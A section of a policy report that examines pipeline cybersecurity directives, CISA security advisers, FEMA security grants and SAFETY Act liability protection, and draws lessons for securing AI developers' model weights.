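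A December 2018 GAO review of the program found that the number of staff in TSA's pipeline security branch had fallen from 14 in 2013 to one in 2014, and that the agency had not updated its risk assessments to reflect current threats. TSA had also failed to define clearly what made a facility critical, and operators of at least 34 of the 100 pipeline systems it ranked as highest risk had told it that they had no critical facilities. Pipeline companies had been left to decide for themselves what was critical, as electric utilities had been when Assante wrote his letter nine years earlier, and they gave much the same answer. Unlike the utilities, they faced no audits.

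In June 2018 two FERC commissioners, one from each party, publicly called for mandatory cybersecurity standards for gas pipelines, but TSA kept the voluntary approach.

On May 7, 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which carries close to half of the fuel used on the East Coast, found a ransom note on one of its computers. The attackers, a criminal group called DarkSide, had entered through an old remote-access account that required only a password. Colonial feared that they might reach the machinery, so it shut down its 5,500-mile pipeline for most of a week. Drivers emptied gas stations across the Southeast. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, roughly half of which the Justice Department later recovered.

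TSA had offered Colonial a voluntary cybersecurity review before the attack, but it had not taken place. The chief executive told Congress in June that the company had not refused the review but had postponed it because of the pandemic and a move to new offices. The postponement broke no rule. A review might or might not have found the account. Multifactor login, which would probably have stopped the attackers, is a basic measure at about the level of SL2. Defense contractors were legally required to use it and often did not, so a mandate without inspection might not have protected Colonial either.

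### Emergency directives and their revision

The first binding orders came within three weeks. TSA can issue a security directive without public comment when it decides that transportation security requires immediate action, and it used that power here. Its directive of May 27, 2021, required operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA, name a coordinator whom officials could reach at any hour, and assess their own weaknesses (Federal Register, 2025). A second directive in July required specific protective measures, drawing on NIST guidelines.

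Operators objected to the second directive, much of which suited office computers better than the equipment that opens valves and runs pumps. That equipment may be decades old, and operators cannot restart it whenever a software update arrives. TSA revised the directive in December 2021 and rewrote it in July 2022, after what it called extensive input from industry (TSA, 2022). The new version set goals and let each company choose how to reach them, as the chemical rules had done. An operator now writes a plan for separating its networks, controlling access and watching for intruders (Dragos, *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F*, 2025) and submits it to TSA for approval.

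Railroads, which received similar directives, complained more loudly. A security official of the Association of American Railroads told Congress in November 2021 that the industry had sent TSA a detailed proposal for working together that summer and received no reply, according to Progressive Railroading's *TSA’s new rail-cybersecurity directives are unnecessary, AAR’s Farmer tells Congress*. Two rail associations later argued in court that the agency had used an emergency power for years to regulate the industry without hearing from it, according to Railway Age's *ASLRRA, AAR File Amicus Brief in Support of Railroads Suit Against TSA*.

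The courts have sided with TSA. In *Grand Trunk Corporation v. TSA* (2025), the Seventh Circuit rejected a railroad's argument that a constant threat cannot be an emergency. The judges noted that some national emergencies have lasted for more than 25 years, and that an interagency board had repeatedly ratified the directives. They also held that TSA does not have to weigh costs against benefits when it issues a directive, though it must for a regulation. In January 2026 another federal appeals court rejected a similar challenge from an airport operator, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSA Defeats Spokane Airport Board’s Cybersecurity Rule Challenge* (2026).

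These rulings show how quickly a government can impose security rules when a law already gives it the power. No American agency has an equally clear power over the security of AI developers, so after a publicized theft of model weights, officials would first have to find a legal basis for new rules or wait for Congress to act.

### A permanent rule still in draft

TSA has said since the early directives that it would replace them with an ordinary regulation. It proposed one, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, in November 2024. The Congressional Research Service reports that the rule would cover about 293 companies, including 115 pipeline facilities and systems, and cost an estimated $2.14 billion over ten years. Higher-risk operators would evaluate their security every year, have TSA approve their plans and use independent assessors.

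The proposal responded to some of the industry's complaints. *Proposed cyber rule for pipeline, rail entities responds to industry concerns* (Livesay, 2024) quotes a TSA official who said that companies' worries about how the government would handle their sensitive information had been a key factor in deciding what they would have to submit. A file of every pipeline's weaknesses would be worth stealing. An agency that collected security plans from AI developers would have to guard them at least as well as the developers guard their own systems.

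Comments closed in February 2025, and by June 2026 TSA had not issued a final cybersecurity rule. DHS's *2026 Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) lists three rules that TSA planned to issue in fiscal year 2026, and the cybersecurity rule is not among them. One of the three requires the government to vet certain railroad, transit and bus employees, the kind of check that chemical plants lost in 2023. The administration has told agencies to reduce regulatory burdens, and the Congressional Research Service considers it unclear whether TSA can finish the cybersecurity rule.

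In the meantime the directives remain. A 2026 notice estimated their paperwork at 80,231 hours a year for about 100 respondents, roughly 800 hours each, according to PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* (2026). Companies also face overlapping rules from other agencies, so a terminal serving both ships and pipelines could have to report one attack to different agencies on different deadlines. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) reported that a separate rule on reporting cyber incidents across all critical industries went to the White House for final review on October 1.

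Pipelines have been under temporary security orders for five years. The orders are binding and TSA enforces them, but they expire unless officials renew them. An operator planning a ten-year investment in new control equipment therefore cannot be sure that the requirements will outlast the next administration. The Seventh Circuit thought that directives were probably the wrong way to establish elaborate compliance programs permanently.

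### Why the failures came first

The same sequence happened again with winter preparation at power plants, even though NERC could by then write binding rules. A cold spell in February 2011 shut down plants across Texas and the Southwest. A federal inquiry recommended that owners prepare better for winter, and NERC issued a voluntary guideline. In February 2021 another freeze disabled many Texas plants, more than 4.5 million homes lost power, and the state counted 246 deaths. FERC approved mandatory cold-weather standards that August.

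| | Power grid | Power plants in winter | Pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary rules | From 1968 | After the 2011 freeze | Guidelines from 2011 |
| Warning | NERC, 2003 and earlier | Federal inquiry, 2011 | GAO, 2018 |
| Failure | August 2003 | February 2021 | May 2021 |
| First binding rules | In force June 2007 | Approved August 2021, in force April 2023 | In force May 2021 |
| Form today | Permanent standards | Permanent standards | Directives renewed yearly |

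In all three cases, officials knew about the weakness and described it in public. But they lacked the political support to impose costs on an industry that opposed them or had other priorities, until the failure created it. Three cases that ended in disaster cannot show that voluntary rules usually fail, since an industry that avoided disaster would attract fewer inquiries. They do suggest that warnings alone seldom make a voluntary program mandatory.

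This is a poor model for AI because a theft of model weights can stay secret. The public failure that prompts legislation might never occur, or might come years later, when someone uses the stolen model.

Defenders of voluntary programs reasonably reply that the early voluntary years produced the rules the government later enforced. FERC has few engineers compared with the industry and could hardly have written a rulebook for the whole grid in 2005. NERC had decades of criteria to convert and produced 107 draft standards in less than two years, 83 of which FERC approved in March 2007. The cybersecurity standards also grew out of a voluntary rule, adopted in 2003. The pipeline industry's experience supports the argument too, because a directive written in haste in 2021 needed rewriting within a year.

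But the reply explains less than it appears to. FERC wanted improvements to 56 of the 83 standards it approved, partly because engineers had written them as advice to colleagues, without saying precisely what would count as a violation. Pipelines also had voluntary guidelines for a decade before Colonial, yet TSA still lacked a workable mandate when it needed one. The difference probably lies in what NERC and TSA learned while the rules were voluntary. NERC recorded violations even when it could not punish them, so by 2003 it knew which rules companies were breaking. TSA did not track which of its cybersecurity guidelines companies followed, and it had little evidence about which measures would work on a pipeline until it ordered operators to carry them out.

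## Government security advisers for private firms

The review that Colonial Pipeline postponed would have been free, and the US government offers similar help to owners in every sector it counts as critical infrastructure. CISA's protective security advisors provide this help throughout the country, and owners can turn them away at any stage.

### One site, step by step

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2012) describes how advisers decide which sites to contact first. Each year they receive a list of high-priority sites in two levels. Level 1 is for the few sites whose loss could do damage on the scale of Hurricane Katrina or the September 11 attacks, and the rest are level 2. Advisers contact level 1 sites first, then level 2, then others that state officials or the department consider important. A company can also ask for a visit.

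The first meeting is an assist visit. According to CISA's *Assist Visits*, the adviser explains why the site matters, how it fits into its sector and what help is available. The company does not have to reveal much at this stage.

The security survey collects much more information. It takes half a day to a day and covers more than 1,500 variables, including guards, fences, lighting, access control and the outside services on which the site depends. The adviser sends the answers to Argonne National Laboratory, a government research center, which scores the site from 0 to 100. The company then gets an interactive dashboard that compares its score with the average, highest and lowest scores of similar sites. If the depot scores badly on physical security, its managers can add a new fence in the dashboard and see how much the score would rise. In 2012 the survey came without recommendations.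 The company now also receives a written report, according to CISA's *Infrastructure Survey Tool (IST)*.

GAO also describes a longer vulnerability assessment, in which a team that included two members of the National Guard spent up to three days at a site. The team's report listed options, such as more cameras, barriers to stop vehicles from entering at high speed, and better guard training. An adviser was supposed to check what had changed 180 days after a survey and a year after an assessment.

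By the end, the government holds a detailed description of the depot's defenses. The company can have this information protected from public disclosure, and the department uses it for analysis, planning special events and managing incidents, according to CISA's *Infrastructure Survey Tool* (2023). The advice is free, but the company pays for any repairs it chooses to make. CISA runs a similar service for computer networks. Its cybersecurity advisors first visit a firm to gauge its interest, and CISA can then scan the firm's internet-facing systems for weaknesses.

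### Reach, delay and results

GAO counted 2,195 surveys and 655 vulnerability assessments in fiscal years 2009 to 2011. There were 88 adviser positions in July 2011, so advisers averaged about eight surveys each per year.

An official told GAO that half of this work was supposed to take place at high-priority sites, but DHS had not written the goal down and could not easily tell whether it was meeting it. GAO's software could match only 11 percent of the surveys to the high-priority list, because the two databases recorded names and addresses differently. DHS staff then checked more than 10,000 records by hand and matched about 32 percent of surveys and 27 percent of assessments. Both figures are well below half, and they do not show how many high-priority sites had never had a survey.

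DHS listed 69 owners who had declined a survey since March 2009. That is very few compared with 2,195 surveys, but advisers did not record refusals consistently, and the list did not include reasons. GAO therefore asked the advisers why owners had declined, and 80 replied. Some owners had told them that a regulator already inspected the site. Others feared that a record of a security gap could make them liable after an attack, or that DHS would not keep their information safe.

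Owners who agreed to a survey or assessment often got the results late. DHS gave itself 30 days to deliver a survey dashboard and 60 days to deliver an assessment report, but in fiscal year 2011 it delivered 60 percent of the dashboards and 84 percent of the reports late. One operator had received nothing ten months after a survey and did not know that a dashboard was due. An adviser told GAO that the delays created "a big credibility problem for me." DHS moved delivery to the web in February 2013, and the number of overdue results fell from 258 in July 2012 to zero by September 2014, according to GAO.

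Evidence on whether sites became more secure is more limited. Advisers followed up with 610 owners between January and September 2011 and found that 126 had completed an improvement. Of those, 102 owners, about one in six of the 610, said they had done so because of the survey. Changes to information sharing, which could be as minor as joining a working group, were among the most common improvements. A DHS analysis in April 2013 found that 26 percent of survey participants and 23 percent of assessment participants reported a completed improvement.

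These figures could be too high, because owners were describing their own conduct to an adviser they knew, and nobody compared them with similar sites that had no survey. They could also be too low. Six of the ten site representatives GAO interviewed said that only the most basic improvements could be finished within 180 days, and 41 percent of the 610 owners had work planned or under way. One site representative told GAO that management considers security one of its most important concerns until budget time. DHS had not asked owners why they did or did not act. Officials worried that too many questions would damage the relationship, a recurring weakness of programs that depend on goodwill.

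That remark points to the limit of free advice. An adviser can show a company a weakness it had missed or give its security manager an argument for the board. Six of the eight sites GAO contacted that had received results used them in this way. But advice does not make a repair cheaper or give the company a larger share of the benefit. An AI developer that has put off SL4 because of the burden probably knows roughly what it is missing, and a survey would not reduce that burden.

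In a 2014 report described in FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, GAO said that DHS offices' assessment methods covered different things, so the department could not combine the results to decide which weaknesses mattered most. Owners complained of fatigue from taking part in several assessments. In a later statement, summarized in Domestic Preparedness' *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, GAO credited DHS with progress on the barriers to voluntary assessments but still wanted guidance to prevent duplication and gaps.

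### Cuts and rehiring since 2025

The current number of advisers is uncertain because published figures on the recent cuts mostly cover CISA as a whole or its regional operations. About 1,000 people left the agency in the first half of 2025, and one employee told Cybersecurity Dive that around 2,200 remained. The administration's fiscal year 2026 budget request proposed cutting the integrated operations division, which includes the regional advisers, from 827 positions to 500, according to Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025).

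The fiscal year 2027 request would cut another $42 million from regional operations and remove 71 field advisers, according to CPO Magazine, which did not say how many are protective security advisors. The administration describes this as consolidating redundant advisers, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*. The request would also remove the dedicated election security advisers, according to Nextgov's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026).

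By the fall of 2026 CISA was hiring again. The White House said that the agency had added more than 200 people to critical roles and expected over 400 more, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. The White House did not say how many would be advisers. In an August letter published by Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026), five Democrats asked GAO to find out how the size and location of CISA's workforce had changed, what the cuts had done to its programs, and what effects infrastructure owners had noticed.

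A funding dispute can interrupt the service even when the staff are still employed. During the DHS shutdown in the spring of 2026, the agency furloughed 60 percent of its workforce and mostly limited its work to imminent threats, according to Semafor's *Hackers hit Patel email while cyber defenses weakened by shutdown*. Preventive work, which includes advisory visits, suffered. Like ChemLock, the voluntary program for chemical plants, the service depends on annual budgets, and no firm has a right to it.

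### Britain's advice to young technology firms

The closest British counterpart is the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA). The government created it in March 2023 as part of MI5, the domestic security service, to replace a body that had mainly advised the owners of national infrastructure. The NPSA advises a wider range of organisations, including technology companies and universities. It covers physical and personnel security, while the National Cyber Security Centre handles computer networks. The NPSA has no power to inspect or fine private firms.

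The two agencies jointly publish *Secure Innovation*, guidance for start-ups working on new technologies and for their investors. It recommends that founders put a board member in charge of security, identify the company's most critical assets, and consider who is behind an investor, supplier or research partner before sharing anything with them. In October 2023 the security services of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined Britain in promoting a common set of principles based on it.

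The American survey starts with how an intruder could get into a site, while the British guidance starts with who might want a company's ideas and how they might obtain them, including by legal means such as buying a stake. The British approach suits an AI company better, because an employee can carry its training methods out of the building in memory. A firm of 20 people can also adopt most of the guidance at low cost, before its habits are hard to change.

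Reading it doesn't commit a firm to anything, though, and there seems to be no public evaluation comparable to GAO's. Frontier developers also no longer need much of it because they already have security departments, but they lack information about the states that target them.

### Putting government staff inside an AI developer

One proposal is to station government security staff at developers. No government has publicly announced such a program. At present, developers can read the advisories that intelligence agencies publish and invite a CISA adviser to visit. Developers that do classified work also have some cleared employees and deal with the defense counterintelligence agency, DCSA, but only because of their contracts. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the NSA's AI Security Center could work with CISA and the intelligence agencies to give developers unclassified information about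 how foreign states target their employees.

Gekker and colleagues also propose that government hackers test developers' defenses, and that the government adapt its clearances and background checks for developers' staff in the most sensitive roles. They think private investment could bring a developer to SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need active support from national security agencies. On this estimate, developers need government staff only for SL5, though such staff could make SL4 easier to reach.

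If an intelligence agency learned that a foreign service was approaching chip engineers through a fake recruiting firm, a resident officer who knows the company could, unlike a visitor, work out within hours which teams were exposed and warn its head of security. The resident would also hear about small oddities that the company would not think to report, such as a contractor who never appears on camera. Gekker and colleagues note that North Korean operatives have obtained American technology jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images, which ordinary background checks can miss.

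Gekker and colleagues describe two ways the government could vet AI researchers in sensitive roles. It could give them full security clearances, or it could run selected checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. A government officer stationed at a company could help it decide which jobs need such checks, but could not lawfully search intelligence files on applicants just because the company asked. DHS refused to offer chemical plants voluntary vetting partly for legal reasons, and Congress or an agency would have to settle the same questions about privacy and appeals for AI developers.

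Classified briefings require a suitable room and listeners with security clearances. DHS already sponsors clearances for some people at private infrastructure companies without classified contracts, so the obstacle for executives is mostly the wait. The wait may be long, since IBTimes UK reported that about 250 of CISA's own prospective hires were waiting for clearances by September 2026. The citizenship requirement is a larger difficulty because many leading AI researchers are not US citizens. A security chief might have to tell a team to change how it works without being able to explain why. Agencies can write an unclassified version of a warning, but it is usually vaguer.

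### Divided loyalty and the duty to report

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant and generally moves them after seven years at most, partly so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect. A resident adviser at an AI developer would be at greater risk of growing too close to the company, because an adviser without legal powers needs the company's goodwill to learn anything. The company might also be a future employer that could pay several times a government salary. Limiting the length of postings and banning advisers from joining the company for some years afterward would help, but the ban would make recruitment harder.

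The company would also have doubts. A resident adviser is one more insider who could leak its methods. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets they learn at work, but an official who moves from one developer to its rival would still know what the first one was doing. The government is also a customer and sometimes an opponent. Anthropic, for example, might hesitate to admit officials even from other departments while its dispute with the Pentagon lasts. Foreign customers might suspect that the advisers were there to collect intelligence, and employees born abroad might feel watched.

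Gekker and colleagues observe that public-private partnerships historically dealt with technologies developed mainly by the government, so it could build in security requirements from the start. At an AI developer, government advisers would be there by invitation, which matters most when they find a serious problem.

A resident officer might discover that hundreds of employees can copy the weights of an unreleased model without setting off an alarm. The officer could ask the company to fix the problem or report it to Washington, but weak security at a private company is not generally a crime, and no American agency has clear authority to order a repair. A DCSA inspector who found a comparable failure in a contractor's classified system could record it, demand a correction and, if the firm did not act, begin the process of ending its classified work.

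Requiring the report anyway would lead a developer to show its adviser less if it expected every weakness to reach the government. Some infrastructure owners refused even a one-day survey because they feared liability. But if the adviser were sworn to silence, the government would be responsible for knowing about a danger and doing nothing.

A written agreement could settle some of this in advance. It could require the adviser to report signs of an actual theft or a foreign agent to the FBI at once, but to take an ordinary weakness first to the company's board, which would have a fixed period to repair it before the adviser told the sponsoring agency. The deadline would work much like the duty that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed for a firm's own compliance director. Because a company could avoid a report by ending the arrangement before the deadline, the agreement would also have to provide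 that the adviser must still report after leaving, or that a company that sends the adviser away loses something it values, such as access to vetting.

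## Public grants and shared costs

Owners who receive security advice still have to pay for the recommended repairs, but governments can cover part of the cost at sites they do not own. The Pentagon reimburses some contractors through overhead, and regulators let utilities charge customers for grid security. Firms with neither arrangement can sometimes get a grant. The United States has run two large such grant programs for about two decades.

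### Port grants

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the Port Security Grant Program with the Coast Guard. The program has awarded about $3.47 billion in some 5,300 grants since 2001, according to FEMA's *Fiscal Year 2026 Port Security Grant Program (PSGP)* (2026). Port authorities, state and local agencies, and companies that run terminals or ferries may apply.

A private company normally pays half of a project's cost in cash, and a public agency or nonprofit pays a quarter. The company's share falls to a quarter if the local Coast Guard commander certifies that the project benefits the whole port, as a shared camera system would. The grants cover planning, equipment, training, exercises and some operating costs. They do not cover ordinary business expenses, experimental projects or anything the applicant bought before the award.

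FEMA's port security grant program is only partly voluntary. Companies can decline the grants, but federal rules require many port facilities to have security plans whether or not they apply for a grant, and FEMA requires applicants to comply with those rules.

Reviewers score each project's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and FEMA multiplies that score by one for the port's terrorism risk. It also caps what the riskiest ports can receive. GAO's *Port Security* (2025) found that in 2024 this scoring method excluded projects in 79 port areas, however effective they were, even though FEMA reserved 5 percent of the money for strong projects at lower-risk ports. Projects in New Orleans and San Francisco won grants with effectiveness scores as low as 7. That year FEMA spent $90 million on 326 projects, about 52 percent of those that reviewers considered qualified, and had no money left for the other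 297.

Port officials and companies in all nine places where GAO held interviews said the grants had reduced risk, though they generally found the effect hard to quantify. In one port, cameras and boats bought with grants helped catch a person who had dropped pipe bombs from a bridge onto vessels. Another port had fewer attempted intrusions after it built a barrier. The people interviewed included grant recipients, who have an interest in keeping the program going. GAO also calculated that 91 percent of the money awarded from 2018 to 2024 went to projects that reviewers, judging from the applications, expected to reduce one of a port's main vulnerabilities.

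Auditors have asked for better evidence for years. In 2006 the department's inspector general found 20 funded projects that reviewers had judged did not meet national security priorities (DHS OIG (2006)). In 2011 GAO's *Port Security Grant Program* reported that FEMA had no measures of the program's effectiveness. When GAO reported again in 2025, FEMA was still introducing a tool to measure reductions in risk.

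In seven of the nine places, people told GAO that the chance of a grant drew them into the voluntary local port security committee. Firms that never win a grant may still take part in the hope of getting one.

### Grants for nonprofits

The Nonprofit Security Grant Program pays for protection at synagogues, mosques, churches, schools, museums and other nonprofit sites that can show a high risk of attack. FEMA's *Nonprofit Security Grant Program (NSGP)* (2026) requires no matching funds because nonprofits tend to lack money and expertise for security. An organization applies through its state and submits a separate vulnerability assessment for each site. Most of the money goes to cameras, stronger doors and gates, access controls, barriers and lighting.

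| | Port program | Nonprofit program |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Port authorities, facility operators, state and local agencies | Nonprofits at high risk of attack, through their state |
| Recipient's share | Usually 50% for companies, 25% for others | None |
| Size of grant | $18,000 to $3.5 million expected in 2026 | Up to $200,000 a site and $600,000 a state |
| Money available for 2026 | $95 million | $300 million |
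| Share funded | 52% of qualified projects (2024) | Under 27% of applications (2025) |

The two success rates are not directly comparable, since the port figure leaves out projects that reviewers rejected.

In the 2025 nonprofit round, FEMA (2026) received more than 6,000 applications and awarded $266 million to nearly 1,600 organizations, an average of about $166,000 each. The approval rate was well below that of previous years, according to Jewish Insider's *FEMA approves only 27% of 2025 Nonprofit Security Grant applications* (2026). FEMA announced the result nearly a year after applications opened and blamed three government shutdowns for more than 120 days of the delay. More than 30 House Democrats had already complained that the Department of Homeland Security was giving applicants too little information (Jewish Insider, *Democrats blast DHS, FEMA over alleged mismanagement of NSGP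 program*, 2025).

By then the 2026 round was open, so organizations had to apply again without knowing whether they had won 2025 grants. FEMA closed applications for the port program on July 24, 2026, and for the nonprofit program a week later. It planned to make both sets of awards by September 30.

FEMA credits the nonprofit program with significant improvements in security. The agency reports allocating more than $2 billion and approving over 18,000 applications, but these totals measure activity and don't show how many of the doors and cameras the organizations would have bought without the grants.

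### Would the owner have paid anyway?

A grant is additional to the extent that it produces security that would not otherwise exist. Suppose 100 terminals each want a $1 million camera system and the government pays half. If 60 of them would have bought the system without help, the $50 million in grants produces only 40 extra systems, and each costs the public $1.25 million. The general rule is

public cost per extra system = price × government's share ÷ fraction of recipients who would not have bought it

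If more than half of the recipients would have paid for everything themselves, a grant that covers half the price costs the public more than paying the full price for only the owners who needed help.

FEMA's refusal to reimburse earlier purchases gives some protection against funding security that owners would have bought anyway. The cash match discourages owners from asking for things they don't value, but an owner willing to pay half may also have been willing to pay the whole price. The nonprofit grants are probably less prone to this problem than the port grants, since many congregations could not have raised the money. Neither program has a maintenance-of-effort rule, which would require recipients to keep up their own security spending, so a terminal could accept $500,000 for cameras and cut its guard budget by the same amount.

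GAO's 2025 audit examined where the port money went and how FEMA chose projects, but not what the owners would have bought without it. Some evidence on that question comes from federal grants that paid American cities and towns to hire police officers in the 1990s. The economists William Evans and Emily Owens found that police forces grew, but by fewer officers than the grants paid for. The effect may differ in size for companies, but any recipient with its own security budget could also use grant money to replace some of its own spending.

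An auditor could measure additionality at ports fairly cheaply by asking the owners of the 297 qualified projects that went unfunded in 2024 whether they went ahead with them at their own expense. The projects that only just missed the cutoff would be the best comparison because they most resemble the funded ones.

### Keeping the equipment running

A grant usually pays to install a security system, while the owner pays to run it. Suppose a government grant covers half the price of a terminal's $1 million system. The system costs $150,000 a year to run and prevents $250,000 a year in losses, so the owner gains $100,000 a year and recovers its $500,000 share in five years. If aging parts then raise the running cost to $300,000 a year, the owner loses $50,000 a year by keeping the system on and will probably switch it off. The government will have paid $500,000 for five years of protection,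 and another $250,000 toward running costs would have covered the owner's losses for five more.

Port grant recipients have three years to carry out a project. Only about 9 percent of the grant money from 2021 to 2024 went to maintaining or sustaining what ports already had. At one port, a grant-funded fire boat is nearing the end of its life after about 15 years in salt water, and local officials doubt they could win enough money to replace it. Others told GAO that replacing a server or software package every few years can be cheaper than paying someone to maintain the old one, but they have to compete for each new grant.

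This would be a serious weakness in a grant for AI security, because the developer would have to keep tolerating SL4's daily burdens long after the government had paid for the hardware.

### Waiting for the grant

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear part of the cost. The prospect of a grant can cause it before any money arrives. Suppose an owner could buy a $1 million system today and avoid $200,000 in losses over the next year. FEMA does not pay for earlier purchases, so buying now would forfeit the chance of a grant for half the price. If the chance of winning is even, close to the odds for qualified port projects in 2024, waiting is worth $250,000 on average, and the owner does better by leaving the gap open for a year.

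Grant rules that exclude purchases made before an award help governments avoid paying for what owners would have bought anyway, but they also encourage owners to delay. A government could prevent much of this delay by announcing a start date and accepting any purchase made after it, although it would then pay some owners who didn't need the incentive. For an AI developer, a delay of months could include the period before a model's release, when a stolen copy is most valuable to a rival state.

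### Proposals for AI developers

Executive Order 14409, the order behind the confidential testing framework for AI models, offers developers little money. The only grant provision in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs the budget office to look for existing funds for AI tools that detect software vulnerabilities. Such tools could make everyone's software safer, but funding them does not subsidize the protection of model weights.

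Gekker and colleagues want much more. They argue that companies should not bear "disproportionate costs" for measures that mainly protect national security. They say each extra layer of protection costs much more than the one before.

One proposal is for secure computing sites that developers would use in partnership with the government. The Energy Department's national laboratories are the natural starting point, because the department already guards nuclear material and weapons secrets. Sharing a site would save developers money even without a subsidy. If three developers each needed $300 million of guards, shielding and isolated networks, and one shared site cost $450 million, each would pay $150 million. Few would build such a site alone, so public money would probably fund security that would not otherwise exist. Partnerships of this type often have contracts of more than twenty years,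 which would help with upkeep. But rival developers would have to trust the site's owner and each other, and a foreign intelligence service could target them all in one place.

Government red teams, groups of official hackers who test a company's defenses, would be a subsidy in kind. They know attack methods that private testers do not, so a developer could not buy the same service. The developer would still pay to fix whatever they found, as facility owners do after a CISA adviser visits.

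A tax credit would be simpler to run but would waste more. Suppose a developer spent $1 billion on security last year and $1.2 billion this year. A 25 percent credit on all of this year's spending would cost the Treasury $300 million, mostly for things the firm was already buying. A credit on the increase alone would cost $50 million. An ordinary credit also gives no immediate help to a company that owes no tax, and it rewards spending whether or not the money bought good security.

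Under an advance purchase commitment, the government would promise to buy a certain amount of AI services from any developer that reached a verified security level. The government would pay only for results, and buying every year would give the developer a reason to keep its protections in place. The difficulty is making the commitment large enough, since the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with frontier developers were worth at most $200 million each.

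### Companies that can afford it

The obvious objection to public grants is that the leading developers are rich. Reuters, citing a source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. At that rate, the company takes in the equivalent of the port program's 2026 budget in about 13 hours. SiliconANGLE reported in July that Alphabet, Google's parent, planned capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion for the year. FEMA requires private terminals to cover half the cost and small congregations to cover none, so a company of this size would presumably be asked to cover more than half. Revenue is not profit, and developers have committed much of their money to chips and data centers, but they could pay for security if they had to.

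A company that can afford a security measure may still have no financial reason to adopt it. Suppose a measure costs a developer $2 billion and saves it $800 million in expected losses. Adopting it would lose the developer $1.2 billion, whether its revenue is $5 billion or $65 billion. To persuade the developer with money alone, the government would have to pay about $1.2 billion, roughly a third of everything the port program has awarded since 2001.

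This reply explains why wealthy firms underinvest, but it does not show that taxpayers should make up the difference. A mandate could force a company that can afford the measure to buy it, at little public expense. One can also fairly argue that whoever builds a dangerous asset should pay to guard it, as chemical companies did under the federal rules. Gekker and colleagues could answer that a developer cannot be expected to defend itself against a foreign intelligence service, just as a shipping company is not expected to pay for a navy. The disagreement is about where ordinary care ends and national defense begins. SL3, which protects against criminals and insiders, looks like a normal business expense. SL5 looks much more like defense, and the two sides would have to bargain over SL4.

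Money also does little to make up for delay. A developer in a race may care more about losing three months than about losing $1 billion. The government can probably help more by providing things a rich company cannot buy, such as intelligence, staff vetting, official red teams and access to guarded sites. Grants make more sense for smaller developers that are short of money, and for research into protections that slow work down less.

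### Conditions attached to the money

Public money usually comes with conditions, and some have little to do with security. Port applicants that use LOGINK, a logistics platform run by the Chinese government, cannot receive a grant. FEMA raises the score of a port project that serves a national priority by 20 percent, and the 2026 priorities include support for immigration enforcement. Nonprofits must submit biographies and résumés for their leaders and board members, and officials can reject the résumés.

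A bonus of this kind may not change much. In 2020 FEMA wanted half of its port grant money to go to cybersecurity, the only national priority that year, and gave cybersecurity projects the 20 percent increase, but they received only 12 percent of the money. Applicants seem to have asked mostly for what they already wanted. A government that wants developers to adopt SL4 would have to make it a condition of payment.

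Grant conditions also let the government check compliance and punish violations. A developer that took a grant and falsely certified that it had met the security terms could be sued under the False Claims Act, which does not normally apply to voluntary pledges. It might also have to return the money. The legal duties a modest grant creates could therefore be worth more to the government than the equipment the grant buys.

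A funding condition becomes a mandate in practice when refusing the money would do serious damage. In 1987 the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, which put less than half a percent of South Dakota's budget at risk. In 2012 it stopped Congress from threatening to withhold all of a state's existing Medicaid money, a loss that could exceed 10 percent of the state's budget. Those rulings don't protect companies, but the size of the loss is a sensible practical test for them too. A $200 million contract is about 0.3 percent of a year's revenue at Anthropic's reported pace, so the company could do without it.

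A shared computing site could be much harder to leave. A developer that had moved its largest training runs there would have to rebuild elsewhere, perhaps losing a year, if it rejected a new condition. The government could then, without passing a law, impose terms that the developer would never have accepted at the start. Before bringing in its first model, a developer would therefore want the contract to specify the security terms, how they could be changed, and a reasonable period for moving out.

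## Legal protection as a reward for joining

A government can encourage firms to cooperate by promising them legal protection. This can appeal even to a company as rich as Google, which has little need of a grant but may still fear lawsuits. The promise costs taxpayers almost nothing, because most of the cost falls on people who would otherwise have sued the firm and won.

### The SAFETY Act

After September 2001, companies that made security equipment worried that a single missed bomb could bring enough claims to bankrupt them. Congress responded with the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002 (SAFETY Act), which limits what victims of an attack can recover from the seller of an approved anti-terrorism technology. Such technologies can include software, guard services and a stadium's whole security program.

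A company applies to DHS with evidence that its technology works and usually gets a decision within about four months, according to DHS's *FAQs*. Officials consider, among other things, the technology's usefulness, the size of the seller's potential liability, and whether the seller would probably keep the technology off the market without protection. The port grants have no equivalent of that last test. DHS seems to apply the test loosely, since a major stadium would hire guards with or without the SAFETY Act.

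The lower grade of approval, called designation, caps the seller's liability. DHS decides how much liability insurance the seller must carry, and that amount is the most that all the victims of one attack can together recover from the seller. If DHS requires $50 million of insurance and an attack causes $400 million in losses, the seller and its insurer owe at most $50 million. Victims must sue in federal court, cannot win punitive damages, and have their awards reduced by whatever they receive from other sources. According to DHS, a designation typically lasts five years, after which the seller can apply to renew it.

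The higher grade, certification, adds the government contractor defense. This defense ordinarily protects a supplier that followed government-approved specifications and disclosed the dangers it knew about (Inside Government Contracts, *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense*, 2015). Courts presume that it applies to a certified seller, and victims can defeat it only by showing that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct in the information it gave DHS. A seller whose work was careless could therefore owe nothing if its application was honest.

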